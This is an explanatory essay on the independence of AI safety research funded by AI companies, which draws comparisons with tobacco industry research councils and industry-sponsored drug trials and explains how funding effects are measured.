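# Independence of AI safety research co-funded by the companies it scrutinizes

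## What company co-funding is and how it can bias research

Company co-funding is an arrangement in which several parties pay for a piece of research and at least one of them is a company with a stake in the result. It has become ordinary in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. AI companies put money into government-run research funds, pay outside organizations to test their models and give researchers free computing. In September 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the resulting position bluntly: the developer largely decides what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears. (All four authors belong to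 a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a stake in this market too.)

### What a company can take back

Forms of support differ mostly in what the company can withdraw, and when.

A grant to a pooled fund gives the company the least control over researchers. Several funders contribute, and a separate body picks the projects and pays the researchers. A company that dislikes a finding cannot cut off the researcher's funding, but it can skip its next contribution, which puts pressure on the fund instead. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed such a fund for AI, with each large developer paying perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even careful legal drafting cannot stop a company from leaving a voluntary scheme. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to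 last six years, into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Kalkar and colleagues still consider the Board wholly reliant on Meta to keep the trust funded.

Under a contract, the company orders a defined piece of work, such as a set of test questions, and the terms determine who owns it and who may see it. A contract can also include a redaction right, the power to remove information from a report before publication. Under a fee arrangement, the company pays to have its own product assessed. It cannot easily take back a fee it has paid, but it chooses whom to hire next time. Kalkar and colleagues point out that credit rating worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top grade for a security from one agency went to another.

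In-kind support is help other than money, such as computing credits, model access, data or staff time. It can run out before the research is finished. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the published terms of the programmes that supported a set of African AI evaluation projects. None offered long-term access that renews automatically, and none of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. One of the projects was Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages by the research community Masakhane. The team controlled the design, but it ran its tests on free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked at OpenAI. The team published independently and the record contains no sign of interference, but losing access would have stopped the work.

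Sometimes a company gives an evaluator access but no money. The evaluator is then financially independent, but still not fully independent, because the company can close the evaluator's account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research outright, which exposes researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" from such penalties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights by contract before a review begins, so that the developer has less room to narrow them if the review produces unfavorable findings.

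### Findings, topics and silence

Whether company money biases research involves three questions that need different evidence: whether the findings are biased, whether the money steers researchers towards some topics and away from others, and whether researchers hold back criticism of the funder. A research group could report every result accurately and never be asked to change a sentence, but work only on topics its funder finds comfortable. Checking its findings would reveal no problem, yet the public would still know less than it should.

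Bias in findings is the easiest to study because researchers can count the findings. To detect steering, they have to compare the studies that exist with the ones that would otherwise have been done. The University of Sydney (2018) reported on a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas in several fields. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research on things it could commercialize and market. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes a wider literature in which some studies find that industry ties skew academic agendas and others find no significant skew. It also points out that much of this work relies on surveys and interviews, and a researcher may not notice what has shaped her own choice of topic. This is a good reason to be especially wary of survey answers that report no influence.

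Criticism that researchers hold back is even harder to detect, because the evidence would be papers that nobody wrote. Adan and colleagues draw on an argument by the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. Her argument is about incentives and does not measure how often people give in to that pressure. Some social media researchers have faced more concrete threats. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platform X sent some researchers notices to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

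### Where influence can enter

Funders can influence research before a study begins, through the choice of question. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, gave the example of gambling. Research funded by the gambling industry tends to look at the psychology and genetics of addicted gamblers, which draws attention away from the product even if the findings are correct.

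A company can also bias research through its choice of which scientists to fund, even if no one commits misconduct. Scientists differ in their methods and hunches, and a company can fund those whose approach already suits it. Even if it never interferes with their work, the funding helps them publish more, win promotion and become editors and reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Their example is heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent in the field because of that funding.

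Company funding can also bias a study's design, including the choice of what to measure. When Twitter (now X) tested whether notes from users could slow the spread of misleading posts, it measured how much engagement fell after a note appeared. Engagement did fall, but most of the sharing had already happened by then, so a measure of total sharing would have shown a much smaller effect.

Limits on data access can make some results impossible to find. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes research transparency, selected laboratories receive data on teenage users but may not request the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had tied harms to specific kinds of content. Without data on that content, even honest outside analysts cannot detect its effects. AI evaluators face a similar problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite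 reports of developers limiting access to details of their models and demanding very fast turnarounds.

At the analysis stage, the researcher decides what counts as a result. Meta's researchers once reported benefits to well-being using a significance threshold of p < .1, which gives a false positive one time in ten when there is no effect, compared with one in twenty under the usual convention. Someone then decides whether to publish. Facebook employees published a paper on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, and they doubt that the company succeeded on its first attempt, but outsiders cannot check.

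Companies also influence how the press, regulators and the public understand evidence after it is published. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 texts on corporate influence over science and identified 19 strategies. Only six concern how studies are conducted and published. The other thirteen include attacking unwelcome work, paying third parties to repeat a message, and lobbying for favourable rules of evidence. Because the review selected texts that investigated such behaviour, it shows what industries have done but not how often. It covers eight industries, including tobacco and gambling, but not technology.

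A check on a study's methods will miss much of the bias that company funding can introduce. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reports that industry-funded studies in several fields tend to favour the sponsor's product, even after accounting for other biases in the methods. A methods checklist does not cover the framing of the question or incomplete reporting.

### Counting favourable results

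Researchers who want to know whether company money goes with favourable results usually start by counting. They collect studies on a subject, sort them by funder, judge whether each result favours the industry, and compare the shares. The measured tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to favour that party is the funding effect. Suppose a count came out like this (the numbers are invented):

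| | Favourable | Not favourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded studies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other studies | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The relative risk divides one share by the other: (80/100) ÷ (60/100) = 1.33. Company-funded studies were therefore a third more likely to come out favourable. The odds ratio divides the odds, which are the number of favourable studies for each unfavourable one: (80/20) ÷ (60/40) = 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67. Both figures are correct, but a reader who takes an odds ratio of 2.67 to mean "2.67 times as likely" will think the increase is 167% rather than a third. The two measures are nearly equal when the outcome is rare and differ more as it becomes common, and favourable results are often common in research on products.

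Real gaps can be much larger. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* covers ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Of the articles with food industry involvement, 55.6% had findings favourable to the industry, against 9.7% in a random sample of the rest, a relative risk of about 5.7 and an odds ratio of about 11.7. The share of unfavourable articles was similar in both groups, so the articles with industry involvement had more favourable findings and fewer neutral ones, roughly as one would expect if companies mostly pay for studies of what their products might do well.

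### The same table without any bias

That possibility is a selection effect, a difference that arises from which researchers or questions funders choose, without anyone changing their conduct. It can reproduce the numbers in the invented table. Suppose any competent study favours a strong product 90% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, whoever pays. The company funds 80 studies of strong products and 20 of weak ones, which gives 72 + 8 = 80 favourable results. Other funders pay for 40 studies of strong products and 60 of weak ones, which gives 36 + 24 = 60. The relative risk is still 1.33, even though funding did not change the result of any study.

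However, selection can also introduce bias. If "strong" and "weak" describe products, the company has merely backed its better ones. If they describe researchers whose methods do or do not tend to favour the company, the arithmetic is the same, but the literature as a whole leans towards the funder. People often attribute the funding effect to research bias, implicitly or explicitly, as *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) observes, but the table alone cannot support that conclusion.

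To tell the explanations apart, one has to compare studies of the same question that have different funders. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, did this for psychiatric drugs, using trials in which different funders had tested the same pairs of drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor, and its rival Eli Lilly made Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, so Oostrom repeated the comparison across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials she could assemble. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. She also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker comparison drugs, so a simple count would have mixed the effect of those choices with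 the effect of sponsorship.

Most of the remaining gap came from which trials were published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the sponsorship effect shrank, and she found little sign that sponsors had biased the trial features she could observe. Her method holds the drugs constant but not the researchers, so the selection of researchers could still explain part of the result. Assigning funders at random would remove that selection effect too. A comparable test for AI would give evaluators with different funders the same version of a model and the same question, and would include unpublished reports.

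### Safeguards, and bias that people only suspect

A conflict of interest can exist before anyone has done anything wrong. *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2018) quotes a standard definition of it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as the validity of research.

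- **Firewall:** a rule or body that keeps the funder out of decisions on grants, methods and publication.
- **Recusal:** stepping out of a decision because of a conflict, as when an evaluator who owns shares in a company leaves its assessment to a colleague.
- **Disclosure:** a public statement of funding and other ties that bear on the research.

Recusal addresses one person's interest but not their employer's dependence on the company's fees. Disclosure does not change the study itself. In Bero's view, as recorded by the National Academies, disclosure does not eliminate these biases and only makes them easier to study.

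Disclosure affects perceived bias, the belief that money has distorted a finding. Actual bias is a systematic error in the finding, and either can occur without the other. Readers may dismiss a sound study because they recognize the sponsor, or trust a skewed one because they don't know about the funding. Both kinds of bias matter to a regulator. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, calls independence crucial to sustaining public trust in the accuracy and integrity of evaluation results.

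Many financial ties between technology researchers and companies may well go undisclosed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook as a funder. Because the first figure counts people and the second counts papers, the comparison suggests that some disclosures are missing but can't show how many. The researchers also found papers that named an industry funder but declared no competing interests. They attribute this to the habits of the field and guess that those who wrote the papers did not think the money was relevant.

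## Tobacco companies' research councils

Outsiders rarely learn what a company wanted from the research it paid for. The tobacco industry is a major exception, because whistleblowers and lawsuits made millions of its internal documents public in the 1990s.

In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was mounting, and the companies had turned to John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, since they could amplify the scientists who doubted the link. In public, the companies said the committee would pay for independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. Bero,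 in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, points to internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson which show that the real purpose was public relations. (Bero co-wrote many of the studies she draws on, and the American Cancer Society helped fund her work.)

### The board and the way round it

The council's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of well-respected researchers who reviewed grant applications, appeared to shield the council's research from industry influence. Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, described the process in *Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his testimony for the tobacco companies in a federal racketeering case. Board members rated each application, and the scientific director used their advice to decide which grants to fund and how large to make them. McAllister had never worked for a tobacco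 company, although he was a consultant to the council when he testified. His account of the grants the board reviewed may well be accurate, but some projects bypassed the board, which was the problem.

From 1966, industry lawyers made many of the council's funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects", which lawyers helped choose and design, and lawyers also helped spread the results. The US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended projects and the companies then approved them. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of the Brown & Williamson papers, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.

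Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a 1978 memo to his chairman that the council had begun as a public relations effort, but that the special projects also served to "find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses". Putting lawyers in charge also helped the companies withhold damaging research from people who sued them.

Seltzer, a scientist the council had funded, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the council supported all kinds of research, including work contrary to the companies' interests. Even if that was true of the council as a whole, it would be a poor defence of the special projects. The same story describes a 1980 paper in which opponents of a California smoking-control measure quoted several recipients of special-project money as debunking the dangers of secondhand smoke, without mentioning who had funded them.

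### Good research on something else

Law firms working for the industry also paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health. Such research can be accurate and useful, but it also gives companies sued by smokers other possible causes of illness to cite in court.

Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects that a scientific board had reviewed and $4.0 million to projects that its own directors, all tobacco executives, had reviewed. Seventy per cent of the board's projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executives' projects dealt with secondhand smoke. The executives thus kept control of much of the research that could hurt or help the companies.

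Some of the research that helped the industry was also unreliable. One study the center funded concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses used it to argue against smoking restrictions. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in the study.

The companies also hid their part in studies published under other people's names. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer. Tobacco companies responded by funding a Japanese study to support their claim that Hirayama had misclassified some of his subjects. A law firm managed the project, an industry scientist supervised it, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. The paper acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not mention the lawyers. E. Yano, one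 of the Japanese investigators, had kept the original data. He later reported that the published analysis left some of it out, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an even more direct intervention. A consultant commissioned by Philip Morris first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. Company executives then persuaded him to write that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the funding, but not how far the company had shaped the article.

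### 106 reviews of passive smoking

In a 1998 study in the medical journal JAMA, Deborah Barnes and Bero looked for a pattern behind such cases. They collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking and asked what distinguished those that found it harmless. Before starting, they predicted that these reviews would tend to be of poorer quality, appear in conference proceedings without peer review, and be written by people affiliated with the tobacco industry.

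They tested the predictions with a multiple logistic regression, which estimated how strongly each factor was associated with a conclusion that passive smoking is not harmful, holding the other factors constant.

| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry sponsorship | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | below 0.1 to 67.5 |
| No peer review | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
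| Lung cancer, against other clinical outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| Heart disease, against other clinical outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Only the confidence interval for industry sponsorship excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no association. Bero labels this factor "sponsored" in her table but describes it in her text as the author's affiliation with the industry. The two can differ, since someone with industry ties can write a review that no company paid for.

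Bero also describes the result as "about 90 times more likely", which treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. To take an invented figure, suppose one in ten unaffiliated reviews found passive smoking harmless, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 88.4 gives odds of about 9.8 to 1, so about 91% of affiliated reviews would find it harmless, roughly nine times the unaffiliated share. With an odds ratio of 16.4, the bottom of the confidence interval, the share would still be about 65%.

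The wide interval suggests that part of the data was sparse. In a plain two-by-two table, the squared standard error of the log odds ratio equals 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where the letters are the four counts. The interval here implies a squared standard error of about 0.74. If every count were six or more, the sum could not exceed 4/6, or about 0.67. So at least one of the four groups probably held five reviews or fewer, and reclassifying one or two reviews could have changed the estimate substantially. This calculation is only approximate because the regression adjusts for other factors. The association is very strong, but the estimate of 88 is imprecise.

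Bero reports no association between an article's quality and its conclusion, but the confidence interval runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The regression also can't rule out a selection effect, in which the companies supported people who already doubted the harm, and Hill's plan was to amplify existing doubters. Executives went beyond selection when they got the review of infant deaths changed, but it took internal documents to show this.

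Research on e-cigarettes has produced a similar gap. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of studies funded by the tobacco industry. The crude odds ratio for finding no harm is therefore (92.3/7.7) ÷ (4.9/95.1), or roughly 230. However, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a review for the health research network Cochrane, examined whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking and reached the same conclusions with and without industry-funded studies. A large funding effect in research on one question need not change the answer to another.

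### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies required the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research to dissolve. Philip Morris started a new external research programme in 2000 with a similar structure, and three of its six advisory board members had been affiliated with the center.

In September 2017, Philip Morris International announced a much larger venture, a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to which it would give about $80 million a year for 12 years, nearly $1 billion in all. The foundation claimed that the tobacco industry could not influence how it spent its money, and UCSF (2017) compared this claim to those of past industry front groups. The foundation's governing documents required it to work towards its stated goals to receive the money, and *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* argues that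 those goals matched the company's agenda. If so, the company had little need to interfere with individual grants.

WHO (2017) refused to engage with the foundation, citing a "fundamental conflict of interest" between the tobacco industry and public health. The foundation's head, Derek Yach, a former public health leader at WHO, told reporters that his work was independent (*WHO tells governments to reject Philip Morris-funded smoking foundation*, Medical Dialogues). In January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada declared that their schools would not collaborate with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco money (*Heated tobacco products*). When the foundation approached WHO again in 2019, the director-general turned it down (*Public health round-up*).

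Some journals had already gone further. *PLoS Medicine* announced in *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) that it would no longer consider papers if a tobacco company had supported the study or the researchers, even in part. Such a rule relies on authors to report their funding, and the source is less obvious when the money comes through an intermediary. In a 2020 article, one doctor declared that neither he nor the research centre he directed had received tobacco industry funding. He had no specific funding for the article, but the centre had received grants from the foundation, so the journal *BJGP Open* had to publish a *Correction* (2021). *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* found that several reviews the foundation paid for relied on industry-funded studies without saying so. For one review, on e-cigarettes and respiratory health, readers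 could discover this only by checking the funding statements of the papers it cited.

The funding agreement ended in 2023, well before its 12 years were up. *Name Change Doesn't Change the Facts* (2024), by the campaigner Richardson, puts the company's last payment at $140 million. In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking, and it now says it neither seeks nor accepts money from tobacco companies (Legg, 2023, *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's rebrand is imminent*, updated after the change). It put most of its remaining money into corporate bonds and US government debt, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*. By June 2025 its chief executive had left suddenly and its tax return showed no large new donors, according to *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025), published by the campaign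 group behind Expose Tobacco.

The renamed foundation is formally more independent than the old one because the company can no longer cut its funding, but the endowment doesn't change the goals that the company helped set. In its *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024), WHO still refused to partner with the foundation, citing the source of its funds and activities that WHO believes still serve the industry's strategy.

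### How far the comparison reaches AI companies

Critics have extended the tobacco comparison to technology companies, most explicitly Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. The comparison fits best with the most respectable councils. An AI company could give generously to a fund with an excellent scientific board while ordering the most sensitive tests of its own models from contractors of its choice. Anyone who examined only the fund would find nothing wrong. A better check is the one that exposed the Center for Indoor Air Research, which is to sort the projects by subject and see who controlled those about the company's own product. The Japanese study is also relevant because a disclosure that names the funder doesn't show who designed the tests or edited the report.

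The comparison is much weaker on intent. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found "overwhelming evidence" that tobacco companies had broken racketeering law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The court's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* imposed liability on those grounds. The ruling also barred US tobacco companies from re-creating the form or function of their old research bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. No court has made a comparable finding about AI companies' funding of safety research. But the tobacco industry's documents took about four decades to come out, and Bero notes that most industries have never had to release theirs, so the lack of public incriminating memos from AI companies is only weak evidence that none exist.

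Cigarettes also have no safe use, so honest research into their health effects threatened the tobacco companies' whole business. Many uses of AI are harmless, and an AI company has commercial reasons to find out whether its model leaks customers' data or gives bad medical advice. Its interests are more likely to conflict with the public's when a finding would delay a release, or when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers.

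Refusing company support would also hinder AI research more than tobacco research. Hirayama didn't need a tobacco company's permission to study smokers' wives. AI evaluators could refuse a developer's money, as the deans refused the foundation's, but they would still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models.

One objection to the tobacco comparison is that it condemns researchers by association with a fraud. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many safety researchers take company support because they share that worry, and likening them to paid tobacco witnesses could drive careful people out of a field where they are needed.

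This is a good reply to an accusation of bad faith, but research can be biased without bad faith. The scientists on the tobacco council's advisory board may have rated every application honestly, but the companies still got good publicity and something other than smoking to talk about.

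## Industry-sponsored drug trials

Drug companies have more reason to fund honest research than tobacco companies had, because many of their products work and regulators demand proof. Oostrom cites estimates that industry pays for 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Most trial reports name their funder, so researchers can sort the results of thousands of trials by funder.

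The main summary of this work is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Bero and colleagues. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together, the papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Not every paper measured every outcome, so each pooled figure is based on only some of the papers.

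| Sponsored studies compared with others | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A relative risk of 1.27 means that if 50% of independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored studies would. This gap is much smaller than those in nutrition and tobacco research. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

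Their search stopped in early 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has newer figures, though it compares trials that industry funded alone with trials that industry co-funded. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the industry-only trials and 80.1% of the co-funded trials, a relative risk of about 1.15. Co-funders may have restrained the companies, or companies may look for partners when they are less sure of a drug.

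### Good methods and favourable results

Cochrane's reviewers also compared the studies on standard measures of bias: whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors were kept from knowing who was getting which drug (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out some outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, and the reviewers found no difference on the rest.

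Such checks don't cover how the sponsor framed the question or which trials went unpublished, so the finding suggests that much of the bias enters before patients enrol or after the trial ends. The check for missing outcomes should catch some of the later bias, but an assessor who has only the published article may not know what the researchers planned to measure.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors read 30 abstracts, with drug names and doses masked, and judged which drug came out ahead. In 27, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company funded them.

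The doses may help explain this. Trials often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out the most effective dose, 20 mg. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested 4 to 8 mg for risperidone, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that, but some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its trials, and competitors consistently used more. Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of this changed the results. Oostrom's data also give some reason for doubt, because the sponsorship effect hardly changed when she compared trials that used the same dose. However, most of her trials tested antidepressants, and her estimate for antipsychotics alone is too imprecise to establish a sponsorship effect.

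A company can avoid testing its drug against a strong rival. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

Choosing the outcome, or endpoint, after seeing the data can also make a failed trial look successful. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a one in twenty chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure. The same review presents evidence that published reports depart from the original protocols, including work by Vedula and colleagues, who used internal company documents to study trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and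 nerve pain.

Such departures seem to be common. According to a history of sponsorship bias in the James Lind Library, Chan and colleagues compared 274 protocols submitted to a Danish ethics committee with the reports that followed. Statistical significance partly determined which outcomes the reports included. The trial investigators denied suppressing data, despite clear evidence that they had.

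Researchers can also set a generous threshold for calling two drugs equivalent. Some of the antipsychotic trials aimed to show only that a drug was about as good as its rival, and Heres and colleagues object that a few counted it as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect.

### Missing trials and generous conclusions

To get a drug approved, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it need not publish them in a journal. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) used the FDA's files to look for unpublished trials. For the antidepressant vilazodone, the files contained two positive trials and five negative ones. Only the positive trials appeared in journals, and they had enrolled 877 of the 2,927 patients, less than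 a third.

Of 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants, 23 had no published results, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Using the FDA's data instead of the journals' reduced the apparent effect of every drug, by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by as much as 41% for nefazodone. Every fluoxetine trial had published results, so the 10% difference must have come from how the articles reported the data.

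A study can report accurate data and still draw an overconfident conclusion. The clearest example comes from animal research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against clogged arteries. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller effects, but 18 of the 19 drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 studies without industry money. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.99 to 1.60. The smaller estimates are an exception to the usual funding effect. Perhaps a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants accurate results, even if it describes them generously in public.

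### What companies choose to study

Besides biasing the answers that studies reach, companies can influence which questions researchers study. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence on how they do this. According to the University of Sydney's summary, the medical industry tends to fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot of money. Food companies typically fund studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, which lets them market manufactured products that contain those nutrients.

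The neglected topics are often ones that would compete with the sponsor's product or draw attention to its harms. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* points out that drug companies fund treatments rather than prevention. Fabbri and others studied projects sponsored by food companies and found that 40% concerned physical activity and only 10% highly processed food. Only two sponsors, Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars, had published enough detail to analyse, so these percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

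Seven of the 36 articles in the scoping review used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These documents are better evidence of intent because they describe strategies such as choosing research topics that would protect a company from lawsuits. Another ten articles drew on researchers' accounts of their experience. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, but opinions on whether industry should shape research largely depended on whether the researcher accepted its money.

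The 19 articles that compared topics by funder, the largest group, can't show what researchers would have studied without company money. If public funders pay for work on prevention, a company that pays only for drug research may not displace anything. Health Action International, a critic of the drug industry, concedes that governments, universities and foundations also favour the diseases of wealthy populations. Company funding does the most damage to a research agenda when it draws scarce researchers away from a question that no other funder will pay for.

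### Whether companies just test better drugs

Companies can reasonably reply that the Cochrane figures reflect a selection effect, because a company about to spend $35 million on a trial has usually tested the drug already and dropped the weaker candidates. The figures on blinding also support the companies' claim that they run trials well. Cochrane's reviewers nevertheless conclude that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, which is more than their comparison can show.

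Oostrom's method deals with much of this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. In manufacturer-sponsored trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% of those on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other paroxetine trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. The estimated sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 16 − 2 = 14 points.

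To combine many such comparisons, she estimated an equation that in simplified form is

efficacy = β × sponsored + (a separate baseline for each drug in each pair) + controls + error

where "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's own manufacturer had a financial tie to the trial and 0 otherwise. Her estimate of β is 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average advantage that a drug showed over its comparison. The baselines account for companies testing better drugs, but sponsored trials also tend to come earlier in a drug's life, when results may be unusually good. Adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect only to about 0.14.

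The effect was 83% of the average advantage when rival companies had funded the trials she compared, and 39% when one side was independent. One would expect this if each company's funding shifts results in favour of its own drug.

How the bias arises is less clear. Differences in patients and trial design that Oostrom could observe explained about 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%. To estimate the role of missing trials, she added the unpublished ones she had found, which cut the effect by 20%. She then assumed that for every trial in her sample there were three more she had not found, all resembling the unpublished ones, and the effect fell by about 90%. If this estimate, which she calls back-of-the-envelope, is roughly right, the published record would mislead even if most sponsored trials were honest and well run.

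These results may not fully apply to other kinds of medicine, because psychiatrists score patients on rating scales, which leave more room for judgment than laboratory tests do.

### Registering trials in advance

Trial registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its main outcome. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial in a public register, often with the outcomes they plan to measure. Anyone can later compare the entry with the published article, or notice that no article exists. Some doctors discount company-funded trials, but they can't do that for trials they don't know about, and journals' disclosure forms don't reveal unpublished trials or changed outcomes.

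The main group of medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication for trials that began in or after July 2005. A 2007 US law required many trials to report their results publicly within a year of finishing. Enforcement has been weak. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of trials comply and notes that the government had never imposed a fine. She could find results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

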